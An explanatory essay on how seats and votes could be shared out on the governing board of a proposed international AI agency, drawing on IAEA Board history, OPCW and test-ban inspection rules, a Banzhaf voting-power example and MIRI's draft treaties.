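# Who sits on the board of an international AI agency: seats and votes in the published blueprints

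## What a governing board decides and how seats and votes are shared out

An international AI agency is a proposed organisation that states would found by treaty to inspect, limit or run the development of the most advanced AI systems. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and AI companies have published blueprints for one, ranging from policy papers to full draft treaties. Many are modelled on an existing agency, often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

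An international AI agency open to every state cannot call all its members together to vote on each inspection, so a smaller board has to act for them. The founders have to decide which states sit on that board and how much each vote counts. The countries where the leading AI companies operate will probably stay away if they are left off the board, but if they control it, the agency may never manage to inspect them.

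### The calls of 2023

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), dated May 22, the company's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Any project above some threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They did not say which governments would direct this authority. They wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of such systems, but that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Fortune (2023) reported the idea the next day, alongside a call from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for a much smaller group, the United States and Europe,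 to work together on regulation.

Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* lists the UN Secretary-General António Guterres, his technology envoy Amandeep Gill and the British prime minister Rishi Sunak among the supporters of a global institution, but they did not all have the same body in mind. Sunak wanted something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where states pool research and do not police each other. Nabil thinks the nuclear model fits AI poorly because private firms do much of the work, the inputs are easier to get than fissile material, and governments disagree about the long-term risks, whereas they mostly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad. This last objection matters for seats because, when members disagree about what counts as a danger, whoever has the votes on the board decides.

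*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, July 2023) sorts the possible institutions into four models. The one closest to the IAEA, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A later literature review, *International AI Institutions*, covers forty-nine proposals for new bodies and lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the questions still open.

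The nuclear analogy suggests one way to share out seats, though the people who used it may not have intended this. The IAEA reserves seats on its Board for the members most advanced in atomic technology. The United States and China now lead the world in AI capabilities "by a substantial margin", according to the *Summary* (May 2026) of a draft treaty against superintelligence by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a ban. If the same rule applied to AI, those two countries would be the first to get seats.

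### Plenary, board and secretariat

Agencies that inspect states usually have three organs. All members meet in a plenary, generally once a year and with one vote each. A smaller board of member states makes the main decisions between those meetings. A secretariat of inspectors and other staff, led by a director-general, does the daily work. At the IAEA these are the General Conference, the Board of Governors and the staff. *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) a Conference of the States Parties, an Executive Council of 41 members and a Technical Secretariat.

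The plenary often ranks highest formally. The OPCW's Conference is the organisation's "principal organ", and it elects the council and can give it guidelines. But the Conference is slow to convene. A member who wants a special session needs the support of a third of the membership, and the session may open as much as 30 days after the request. The council, by contrast, has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a site where another state suspects a breach.

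The IAEA's plenary is weaker still. Under the IAEA statute, it may discuss and recommend anything, but it can only approve the Board's budget or send it back, and it can suspend a persistent violator only on the Board's recommendation. Inspectors report any breach they find to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then decides whether a breach has occurred and, if so, tells the members and the UN Security Council. A group of states that can block a Board decision can therefore stop an inspector's report from becoming an official finding.

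The secretariat also can't easily bypass the board. The IAEA's Director General works under the Board's authority and control. The Washington think tank FDD (2021) pointed out in a memo that the OPCW's director-general cannot ask to investigate a suspicious site on his own authority.

### Decisions that a state could abuse

Abuse here means using a board power for national advantage and against the purpose of the treaty. A state could shield its own or an ally's projects from the agency, or harass a rival by directing the agency against a project that has broken no rule. In an AI agency, the powers most open to abuse are those over inspections, computing limits, the choice of director-general and access to what inspectors learn.

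For inspections, what happens if the board does nothing matters a great deal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the whole council vote it down as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. On a council of 41, that takes 31 votes, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state can take part. The treaty text of the CTBTO, the organisation behind the ban on nuclear tests, has the opposite default. The council must approve a request before inspectors travel, and after their first progress report, due within 25 days of the approval, a majority of all council members can end the inspection.

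The chemical weapons rule makes it hard for council members to shield a state from inspection, but it leaves more room for states to harass others with requests. Requiring prior approval has roughly the opposite effect. Both treaties provide for penalties to deter harassment. The OPCW's council considers whether a state that abused its right to request an inspection should bear costs of the inspection, and the test-ban council can suspend an offender's right to request inspections or to serve on the council. These penalties apply only to the state that requested the inspection, not to council members who vote to protect a friendly state.

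Setting computing limits is a less familiar kind of power. MIRI would have the agency monitor any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic done) and ban runs above 10²⁴. For comparison, MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵. The agency's technical body could change these thresholds, subject to a council veto, and its director-general could change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days without council approval. A state that controlled such decisions could push for a limit that allowed the runs its own companies needed but blocked the slightly larger ones a rival's companies were about to try. It could also shield its own laboratories through exemptions, since MIRI's draft lets the technical body authorise some specialised runs, such as those for medicine or safety research, and "specialised" could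 be read generously in their favour.

The director-general matters because the office handles so much of an agency's work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general checks that an inspection request meets the formal requirements, picks the inspection team and issues its mandate. The IAEA's Board appoints its Director General for four years with the plenary's approval. At the OPCW, the council recommends a candidate and the plenary appoints, for four years with one possible renewal. MIRI's proposal has the council alone make the appointment. A state with enough influence over the choice could install someone loyal or merely timid, and a director-general who hopes for a second term has a reason not to upset the states that control reappointment. Both the IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid staff to take instructions from governments and forbid governments to try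 to influence them, but these rules are hard to enforce when a government only hints at what it wants.

Another question is who may see what the inspectors learn. Under the test-ban treaty, as the CTBTO's booklet (2023) sets it out, all parties have equal access to the monitoring data, with protection for confidential information about civil and military sites. That works tolerably for seismic readings, which do not reveal how to build a bomb. An inspector at an AI company may see training code and data that a competitor could use at once, so equal access for all members would spread the methods that the agency wants to contain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows an inspected state to withhold secrets unrelated to the treaty, but inspectors at an AI laboratory would probably be there to check how the developers trained the model, which is the laboratory's most valuable secret.

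MIRI therefore leans towards secrecy. Its draft suggests having staff review sensitive data in person at the training site. It also keeps the details of the agency's own model tests secret unless the director-general judges that releasing them would lower the risk of human extinction. These rules guard against leaks to the wider membership, but they leave a small group who could hide a bad result or pass a rival's methods to their home countries.

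### Kinds of seat and kinds of vote

A permanent seat belongs to a state named in the treaty, with no test or election, as with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A designated seat goes to a state because it meets a test, such as being among the most advanced in a technology, and in principle the state loses the seat when it stops meeting the test. An elected regional seat goes to a state that the plenary elects from a given part of the world, and the seat usually passes to another state after a term or two.

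Existing boards combine these methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides all 41 council seats by region, for two-year terms: nine for Africa, nine for Asia, five for Eastern Europe, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, ten for Western Europe and others, and one that rotates between Asia and Latin America. Within those regional shares, 16 seats go, "as a rule", to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. The big producers can therefore usually count on a place, though no state has a permanent seat.

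Each member of the OPCW's council and the IAEA's Board has one vote. Under weighted voting, some members' votes count for more than others', as with shareholders, and the weights might depend on investment, population or computing power.

Voting rules also set how many votes a decision needs. That number depends on the fraction required, such as more than half (a simple majority) or two thirds, and on whether the fraction applies to the members voting or to all members. The IAEA Board decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting, with a quorum (the number who have to attend for a vote to be valid) of two thirds of its members. On a board of 30 with these rules, 20 states could meet and 11 could carry a decision. The OPCW's council needs two thirds of all its members on matters of substance, which is 28 of 41, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

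Any 14 members of that council can therefore form a blocking minority and stop a substantive decision by voting against it or staying away. A member with a veto is a blocking minority of one, and unanimity, the rule in MIRI's draft council, gives every member a veto. High thresholds protect small states from being pushed around by large ones, but they also protect a violator that sits on the council and can get 13 other members to side with it.

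### Why votes are not the same as power

With weighted votes, a member's share of the total can be a very bad guide to its influence. Suppose a board has three members, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1, and a decision needs 51. B and C have equal influence, because A can reach 51 with either of them, while B and C together have only 50.

The usual way to check this is the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote can change the outcome. The first step is to list every group of members that could vote yes and see which groups win. The next is to mark each swing, which is a case where one member of a winning group could make the decision fail by switching to no.

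| Voting yes | Votes | Passes with 51? | Members with a swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | No | |
| B | 49 | No | |
| C | 1 | No | |
| A and B | 99 | Yes | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | Yes | A, C |
| B and C | 50 | No | |
| A, B and C | 100 | Yes | A |

When all three vote yes, B can drop out (51 votes remain) and so can C (99 remain), but if A drops out only 50 remain and the decision fails. A therefore has three swings, B has one and C has one, five in all. A member's index is its own swings divided by the total:

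- A: 3/5, or 60 per cent
- B: 1/5, or 20 per cent
- C: 1/5, or 20 per cent

B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power. No group can win without A, so A has a veto even though the rules don't grant one.

The threshold matters as much as the weights. If the board raises it from 51 votes to 52, A and C can no longer win together. The only winning groups left are A with B and all three together. A and B each have a swing in both groups, and C has none, so the index becomes 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C. B's share of the power has risen from a fifth to half, and C's vote can never change the result. A two-thirds majority would have the same effect.

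Lionel Penrose devised this measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to attack the voting rules of a county board in Nassau County, New York. As Banzhaf described that board, its six members held 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and a decision needed 16. Any two of the three largest could win together, and none of them ever needed the other three members, who held 5 of the 30 votes and had no power at all. (He got some details of the county's rules wrong, but the arithmetic holds for the board he described.)

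A weakness of the index is that it treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. States have allies and rivals, and accounting for these can change the result considerably. For example, if A and B are rivals who never vote together on the board with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a threshold of 51, only A and C together can pass anything. B, with 49 of the 100 votes, can neither carry a decision nor block one.

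## How the IAEA fills its Board and why the rule has been hard to change

The states that drafted the IAEA's statute in the 1950s considered and rejected both permanent seats and weighted votes for the Board. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), written by two men who had worked on the American side of the talks, gives the reasons. Weighting votes by contribution failed largely because contributions in different kinds of nuclear material were so hard to compare. Permanent seats for the leading atomic powers failed because nobody could find a long-term test of who should have one. The drafters settled on designated seats, with a test that the Board reapplies every year. All ten states that took the main designated seats in 1957 also had designated seats in 1973.

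### Two routes onto the Board

Under Article VI of the IAEA statute, the outgoing Board designates some of the next Board's members, and the plenary elects the rest.

The outgoing Board makes its designations first, at least sixty days before the plenary's yearly session. It picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of uranium and thorium. It then adds the most advanced member from any area that has none of the ten. The statute lists eight areas: North America; Latin America; Western Europe; Eastern Europe; Africa; the Middle East and South Asia; South East Asia and the Pacific; and the Far East. In practice this adds three states, which makes 13 designated seats. If the ten came from four areas instead of five, the Board would have to designate 14 states and would grow from 35 members to 36 without any amendment.

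A designated member sits for one year, and the Board may designate it again every year without limit. Elected members sit for two years. The plenary fills 22 elected seats, divided like this:

| Area | Elected seats |
| --- | --- |
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
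| Shared by the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East | 1 |
| Shared by Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |

North America has no elected seats. A state that leaves one of the twenty ordinary area seats cannot win another for the following term, although the wording of Article VI does not seem to extend this bar to the two shared seats. The states of each area normally agree among themselves whose turn it is to be elected, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board that draws on the agency's archives.

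The statute does not define "most advanced", and the Board does not publish a ranking. The Board told the plenary which designated members were there as world leaders and which as leaders of their areas only in 1957. By the 1990s it was designating members in alphabetical order. A consultative group of member states found this satisfactory for the time being, according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995). With an alphabetical list, the Board does not have to say which state ranked tenth and which eleventh, and it is difficult for an outsider to show that a state should have lost its place.

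### What 13 votes out of 35 can do

Each member has one vote, so a simple majority is 18 when all 35 vote. The 13 designated members need five elected members to pass a decision, while the 22 elected members can pass one without any designated members. But if ten elected members are absent, the 13 designated members are a majority of the remaining 25.

Decisions on the size of the budget need two thirds of those voting, which is 24 votes if all 35 members vote, so 12 votes against are enough to block one. The 13 designated members can therefore block a budget on their own, even if one of them votes for it. The 22 elected members can't pass a budget unless at least two designated members join them.

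The Board's quorum is also 24. If all 13 designated members stayed away, only 22 members would be left and the Board could not decide anything, even matters that need only a simple majority. This is the designated members' strongest power, at least on paper, but using it would be very conspicuous, and any 12 Board members could do the same.

If the 13 voted together on ordinary questions, they would decide the outcome in 99.6 per cent of the ways the 22 elected members could vote, by the Banzhaf method of counting swings. The elected members can split between yes and no in 2²², or 4,194,304, ways, and the bloc would decide the outcome in all but 18,218 of them. Its vote would make no difference only if four or fewer elected members voted yes, which is too few for the bloc to pass the proposal, or if 18 or more did, which is enough to pass it without the bloc.

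But the 13 are not a bloc, and almost the only interest they reliably share is keeping their seats. The United States and the Soviet Union both had designated seats on the first Board, and China has had one since 1984.

### The bargain of 1955 to 1957

The early plans for the IAEA had it working partly as a bank, which would take in nuclear material from the few states that had any and supply it to others for peaceful use. The states contributing material expected to run the agency. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, the first American outline of 1954 would have put the main contributors on the Board and perhaps given them special voting privileges over how the material was allocated.

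By August 1955 eight states had agreed on a draft that gave the Board 16 seats. Five would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five to the main producers and contributors of source material (uranium and thorium), and six to states elected by the plenary. The United States sent the draft to 84 governments, and 40 replied. Israel commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

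Most of the states discussing the draft accepted that the largest contributors should have seats, but the seats for producers were much less popular. Mayhew reports that Burma feared a "monopoly" by some countries on the Board, and that Denmark feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. Egypt wanted any state claiming a seat because of its superiority in atomic energy to prove that superiority. Belgium, then one of the main producers of source material, replied that there would be no agency without the producers, and that representation was therefore "a right accruing to them".

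Belgium's argument works for an agency that depends on its members' uranium, but it is weaker for one whose main job is inspection. A state that supplies uranium contributes to the agency, while a state that only has an advanced nuclear industry adds to the inspectors' work. The final text nevertheless gave the main designated seats to the "most advanced" states and dropped the earlier reference to contributors. Bechhoefer and Stein wrote at the time that the top five effectively had permanent membership for as long as they kept their lead, whether or not they contributed to the agency.

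Twelve states revised the draft in Washington in early 1956. India, one of the twelve, warned that a Board under the control of a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. It was also the first to propose dividing the world into eight areas, and the group adopted a slightly altered version of its list. The new draft had 23 seats:

- Five for the most advanced states in the world, and one for the most advanced state in each area that those five left uncovered, which made ten.
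- Two that passed each year among four other producers (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal), and one for a supplier of technical assistance. None of these three members could keep its seat for a second year running.
- Ten for states that the plenary elected.

The twelve states in the Washington group benefited from their own formula. Eleven of them held designated seats on the first Board, in 1957, out of 13 such seats, and the twelfth, Belgium, was on the list of producers waiting for a turn. India had complained most memorably about privilege on the Board, but it gained some of that privilege by taking the designated seat for South Asia. Its warning was not necessarily insincere, and its area system did force the Board to designate a state from every part of the world, which the 1955 draft had not done.

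In the autumn of 1956 more than eighty states met in New York to settle the statute. Liberia proposed a ninth area, so that Africa and the Middle East would each be sure of an elected seat, and lost by 31 votes to 15. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked that Africa and the Middle East, then a single area, have two of the ten elected seats. That proposal failed on a tie of 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions. The United States and the Soviet Union both urged the conference to keep the formula unchanged, and it approved the whole article by 71 votes to 1. The critics got two concessions. The plenary would consider a review of the statute at its fifth annual session, and African, Asian and Latin American states received all six elected places on the commission that prepared the agency's launch.

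### Enlargement without eviction

Africa's grievance resurfaced almost immediately, in 1957, when the plenary failed to elect Morocco, the candidate of Africa and the Middle East, to one of the three elected seats not tied to any area. South Africa said the negotiators in Washington had informally agreed that this seat would go to Africa and the Middle East and the other two to Latin America. Several states denied being party to such an agreement.

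The plenary responded in 1961 with an amendment that added two elected seats and wrote the area's share into the statute. At the same session it again failed to elect an African state, which India called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend its meetings without a vote, which a few members described as second-class membership. The amendment took effect in 1963 and brought the Board to 25. The episode is an argument for putting regional shares into the treaty itself, since the earlier promise, which most of the voters had not made, was broken at the first election.

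The next enlargement followed from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, which required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. Those states now had far more at stake in the Board's decisions, and many wanted a larger say. By February 1970 a committee of the Board had eight competing plans before it. Pakistan argued that if any states deserved permanent seats, only those with nuclear weapons did. Belgium proposed designating states by criteria such as the generating capacity of their nuclear power stations. The American delegate conceded that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members".

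The winning plan began as an Italian proposal. It removed the three rotating designated seats for producers and suppliers of assistance, and raised the number of "most advanced" states from five to nine. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried to cut the nine to seven, because they expected the two extra seats to go to Western Europe. They lost, and the plenary adopted the plan by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. When the amendment took effect in 1973, West Germany and Italy were both designated members.

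This quarrel shows how political a technical test can be. The dispute was over where to draw the line, and both sides could work out in advance which countries a cutoff of seven or nine would let in. They could argue about this even if they agreed that West Germany was more advanced than some other state. Members of an AI agency could have the same argument over whether to designate the two or the five most advanced states.

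The 1973 Board had 34 members, 22 of them elected. This shifted the balance more than the earlier enlargement had, because the designated members could no longer choose their own successors without elected members' votes. They could have done so on the Boards of 1957 and 1963, when, counting the three in rotating seats, they outnumbered the elected members by 13 to 10 and then by 13 to 12.

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats on the Board, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 23 per cent of the agency's members (25 of 109) but 15 per cent of the Board's seats. Pakistan calculated that states in these two areas waited more than nine years on average for a turn on the Board, compared with less than six for states elsewhere. The United States answered that technical advancement and financial support should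 count alongside geography. Bangladesh's delegate said this was a new definition of fair geographical distribution, based on "abundance of technical knowledge".

In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request to two seats but still could not get agreement. For years afterwards the Board discussed the matter and reported to the plenary, which told it to continue. By 1981 the United States, Canada and several other states were saying openly that the Board did not need to grow.

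In 1984, the People's Republic of China joined the IAEA. The Board recommended "unanimously and even without any discussion" that a tenth "most advanced" seat be added so that China could have one. The plenary approved the change at its next session. It did not formally take effect until 1990, but China has held a designated seat since 1984. After the Board agreed to add this seat, Canada questioned whether it was proper to reopen the matter of elected seats so soon.

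The Board accepted one powerful newcomer in a few months, while two areas with 41 members between them in 1977 had been asking for more seats for seven years without getting any. One can defend the difference because China's absence would have damaged the agency's work in a way that a third seat for the Middle East and South Asia could not repair, and because the Board only had to apply its existing test to a new member. But if the Board had applied that test strictly to a list of nine, China would have displaced whichever state now came tenth. No state lost its seat, because the Board lengthened the list instead.

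South Korea and Ukraine later raised the same difficulty. In the 1995 consultations, five delegations supported lengthening the list from ten to twelve, with a gentlemen's agreement that these two countries would take the new places. The Board could have designated them under the existing statute if they were among the ten most advanced states, but it would have had to drop two others.

### Six measures and no agreement

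Larger reforms failed partly because states could not agree on what distribution of seats would be fair. In 1982 Spain proposed a formula under which the Board would grow with the agency's membership, and designated seats would go to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, a measure anyone can check. Developing countries largely ignored the proposal and kept asking for their five elected seats. Chile objected that a later version would shrink Latin America's share of the Board.

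By the middle of the decade Spain had settled on a Board of 44, and Italy had proposed a different plan for the same number. Belgium defended the Spanish plan because it preserved a "blocking third", and said no reform without one had any chance of success, "however regrettable that might seem". The United States argued that a Board that size would make consensus harder to reach, cost more to administer, and might turn an executive body into something like a legislature. Italy and its partners answered that a larger Board would bring in more medium-sized states without nuclear weapons and satisfy the areas with too few seats.

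In 1988 a working group under a Brazilian chair compared six ways to divide the seats between areas:

- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the level of nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- production of source material
- financial contributions to the agency

No measure could win general support, because population would favour the areas that include India and China, while financial contributions would favour rich regions with far fewer people. In its report, the group wrote of "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the standard for the Board. The only practical result of nine meetings was that two of the Board's committees opened to states not on the Board, a change that needed no amendment.

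From 1995, an expert group open to all members worked on criteria for the designated seats that combined several measures. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) includes the group's list. The main headings were nuclear reactors, the production and processing of nuclear fuel, safety, research, uses such as medicine and farming, help to other states, and non-proliferation. Each heading had its own indicators. Some were numbers, such as the count of power reactors or research papers, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country had an independent regulator. The experts noted that a few, such as "commitment to universal nuclear disarmament", were difficult to measure.

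The list of criteria had a fair measure of support, but the experts could not agree how much each one should count. Without weights, the list could not be used to rank countries. A country with many power stations and little research could rank above or below one with the opposite profile, depending on the weights, and every government could work out which weights suited it. The Chairman of the Board suggested using the criteria as loose guidelines, and doubted that agreement on the weights was necessary "or perhaps even possible".

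The experts noted that opinion was divided on two items in the list, a state's financial contribution and its record on safeguards (the IAEA's inspection system) and non-proliferation. The second is the most relevant to the question of abuse. In 1995 the Philippines had suggested that only states in the NPT or a comparable arrangement should sit on the Board, which would have put India's place in doubt because India has never joined the NPT. Forty years after the agency's founding, its members still had not agreed that the states supervising nuclear inspections should have a good record on nuclear weapons.

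An AI agency would probably find it even harder to set weights. It would have to compare a country that trains the strongest models with one that makes the chips, and decide how much each should count relative to a country that only hosts the data centres. The nuclear experts at least worked with a technology whose main parts had been stable for decades.

### The amendment of 1999

In 1997 the Chairman proposed a single package to settle the dispute. It would have abolished the worldwide "most advanced" category and divided 17 designated seats among the eight areas, for a Board of 41. It would also have adopted the criteria as guidelines and assigned every member state to an area. The African Group and Morocco had their own plans, and the package failed within months.

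Japan proposed a new text in 1998, and on 1 October 1999 the plenary adopted an amendment based on it. The amendment would raise the designated seats from 13 to 18 and the elected seats from 22 to 25. It is still not in force more than 25 years later.

The amendment has to pass two tests. The first is the ordinary rule for changing the statute, which requires two thirds of all members to formally accept an amendment. Mayhew counts 60 acceptances by 2017, 64 by 2023 and 68 by 2025. The number required has also risen, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, because new states keep joining the agency. The amendment gained an average of one acceptance a year between 2017 and 2025, and it was still 52 short. At that pace, it would not reach two thirds until the late 2070s, even if no other state joined the IAEA.

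The other test applies only to this amendment. The Board and then the plenary must each approve, by ninety per cent of those present and voting, a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas. On a Board of 35, four votes against would defeat the list. Any later change to it would also need consensus within the areas affected. This condition largely met the demands of the Arab Group. In 1998 the group had said it could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace.

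No official list of this kind exists. Mayhew asked a number of governments whether there was a draft. Some replied that even a draft would be too politically sensitive, and others said there were several.

Meanwhile, the Board now represents a much smaller share of the membership. The first three membership figures in the table come from a complaint Egypt made in 1983. The 2025 figure is calculated from the 120 acceptances that would make up two thirds of the membership.

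| Board | Members of the IAEA | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | Share of members with a seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 60 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 38% |
| 1963 | 75 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 33% |
| 1973 | 103 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 33% |
| 2025 | about 180 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 19% |
| 2025, if the 1999 amendment were in force | about 180 | 18 | 25 | 43 | 24% |

The last row helps to explain why some members now think the amendment is out of date. The amendment would recover only a small part of the lost ground. Although the reform began as a demand for more elected seats, five of its eight new seats would be designated ones, which would raise the designated members' share of the Board from 37 to 42 per cent. It would also be slightly easier for them to form a majority, because the 18 designated members would need only four others to reach 22 votes, while the present 13 need five others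 for a majority.

The number of acceptances needed to amend the IAEA's rule for choosing its Board rises as the agency gains members, so the rule becomes harder to change as it becomes less representative. Founders of a new agency could avoid some of this problem with a treaty that requires the seat rule to be renewed after a fixed period, or that counts acceptances against the membership on the day an amendment passes.

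### States that belong to no area

The missing list also leaves some states with no chance of election. Only a state that belongs to an area can stand for one of its seats, but the secretariat does not assign states to areas, and no area has to admit a state that applies. Diplomats call the states left outside "arealess", and Kazakhstan circulated the names of 17 of them in 2023.

The problem dates from the agency's founding. JTA's *Israel Protests Naming of Egyptian to Atomic Energy Organization* reports that an Egyptian was chosen as governor for the area to which Israel had just been assigned. Israel's delegate, Ernst Bergmann, protested that a governor from an Arab state would never represent Israel's interests, and then abstained. Israel later appeared on the list of states that belonged to no area.

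In a 1997 memorandum, the Chairman set out the legal objection to permanently excluding some states from the Board. The statute makes all members sovereign equals, and a state that can never serve is not equal to one that can. He attached a draft list that grouped states by geographical proximity, for elections only. It placed both Israel and Kazakhstan under the Middle East and South Asia.

Kazakhstan told the plenary in 2021 that it had been trying to join an area for thirty years. In 2023 the plenary voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, for a resolution that encouraged the areas to be flexible, which was about as much as it could do. A group of sympathetic states then suggested, without success, that an area that had left an application unanswered should give up one of its elected seats, once, to a state without an area.

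Kazakhstan finally joined the Far East area by threatening to contest the area's seat on the Board. Just before the 2025 plenary, it announced that it would stand against the Philippines, whose turn it apparently was. After intense bargaining, much of it on the floor of the hall, the two sides agreed that the Far East would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless somebody objected by November. The 1997 draft had listed Kazakhstan under the Middle East and South Asia, and a more recent proposal had listed it under Eastern Europe, so geography evidently did not settle where it belonged. Twelve states still had no area in September 2026, and most of them had not accepted the 1999 amendment, although its list would give them one.

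Regional seats are often the answer to the worry that designated seats favour the strong. But the IAEA's arealess states, which belong to no regional group, show that when a region's members control who joins it, they can shut out a rival as effectively as a great power could, without a veto or a vote. A treaty can avoid this by assigning each member to a region from the start.

### How South Africa lost its designated seat

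South Africa held a designated seat from 1957 as the most advanced state in its area, and lost it in 1977. The case shows that the Board can drop a designated member for its conduct, but it is weak evidence that the Board would do the same to a stronger state.

In September 1976, the IAEA's plenary asked the Board to review South Africa's yearly designation as a member (*Designation of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1976). It held that the apartheid regime could not represent Africa's interests, and noted that South Africa and the rest of the continent did not cooperate at all on the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

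South Africa's delegate replied the same day, in a statement printed in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976). The delegate argued that Article VI let the Board consider only two criteria, how advanced a state's nuclear technology was and where the state was located, and that no resolution of the plenary could add a third.

The Board still dropped South Africa. According to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1978), the South African delegate told the plenary on 29 September 1977 that the Board had broken the statute by refusing to designate his country. He said that nobody had suggested any other African state was more advanced, and that the Board had relied on arguments "of a purely political nature".

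Egypt probably took the designated seat. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976) lists Egypt as the winner of a shared elected seat that it was to hold until 1978. The 1977 document of the same title records that the plenary chose Senegal for the same kind of seat that year, which suggests that Egypt had moved to a designated one.

South Africa had a strong case on the wording of Article VI, under which the Board "shall designate" the most advanced member in each area, regardless of conduct. The decision stood anyway. Because a designated seat lasts only a year, the Board could leave South Africa off the next list without having to expel it, and Article VI does not require a two-thirds vote for designations. By comparison, suspending a member from the agency takes a two-thirds vote of the plenary as well as the Board's recommendation.

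The balance of seats on the Board may also have mattered. After the 1973 enlargement, the Board had 22 elected members and 12 designated ones, so the elected members could win a vote even if the designated members all voted together. They could not have done so on the 1963 Board, which had 12 elected members and 13 designated ones.

Still, South Africa was easier to remove than the states that would lead an AI agency. The other members from its area wanted it gone, and Africa kept the designated seat after it left. By contrast, the agency needs the cooperation of a state near the top of the worldwide list, and that state's allies are likely to sit on the Board too. South Africa's removal was also over apartheid, which most member states had already condemned, and had little to do with its conduct on the Board. The case is no evidence that a majority would unseat a leading state for obstructing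 inspections.

Some governments also thought that conduct should not count. IAEA minutes record that when Nigeria urged a committee of the plenary in 1977 to reject South Africa's credentials as well, Britain replied that only their form mattered. The United States, West Germany and Japan agreed. All four could say that they opposed apartheid and were only defending the rules. But their position also suited states with designated seats, because a Board allowed to judge South Africa's conduct might later judge theirs.

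South Africa eventually returned to favour. In 2016 the Board elected it chair for the first time since 1959, according to SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016).

### A self-perpetuating Board or an effective one

Iran has criticized this system most harshly in recent years. According to Mayhew, it began complaining to the plenary in 2015 that a few states with advanced nuclear industries enjoyed a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of the Board. In its view, the plenary, where every state has a vote, had become subordinate to a body on which most members could never sit. Britain replied that the Board was the agency's "highest policy-making body", and other members defended it as the executive organ. The United States said the 1999 amendment was the proper way to change the Board's composition.

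Iran is not a neutral critic, because the Board has repeatedly voted on its nuclear programme, but its description of the membership is close to what the American delegate conceded in 1969. The lists of designated members also support it. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States were all on the lists of 1957, 1963 and 1973. Of the ten main seats of 1957, only Latin America's changed hands, going from Brazil to Argentina and back to Brazil.

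"Self-perpetuating" is less accurate, because since 1973 the designated members have not had enough votes to renew their own seats. Each year they have depended on elected members to accept the list. Elected members may do so because the list is correct, since a state with a large nuclear industry does not usually lose it in a year or two. Or few of them may want to offend a powerful government over a seat they could not take themselves. The lists would look the same under either explanation. The cases of China, and of South Korea and Ukraine, suggest that governments would rather add a seat than remove a current member.

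The need for an effective executive is also a good reason to keep the Board fairly small and give leading states some seats. An agency that decides on inspections needs a body that can meet at short notice, and a Board with one seat for every three members, which the African Group wanted in 1995, would now have about 60. The states with the most nuclear technology bring expertise, and they might have ignored a Board that left them out. But this does not explain why the Board made room for China within months and has made none for additional African members since 1973. The American reply to Iran is weaker still, because it refers critics to an amendment that was 52 acceptances short in 2025.

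## Two MIRI drafts: five permanent seats, then a council of two

The IAEA's founders rejected permanent seats because nobody could find a lasting test of who should have one. MIRI's September 2025 draft treaty avoids this problem by using an existing list. It reserves five seats on the board of a new AI agency for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). In November 2025, MIRI's researchers published another draft, under which the United States and China would run the arrangement together.

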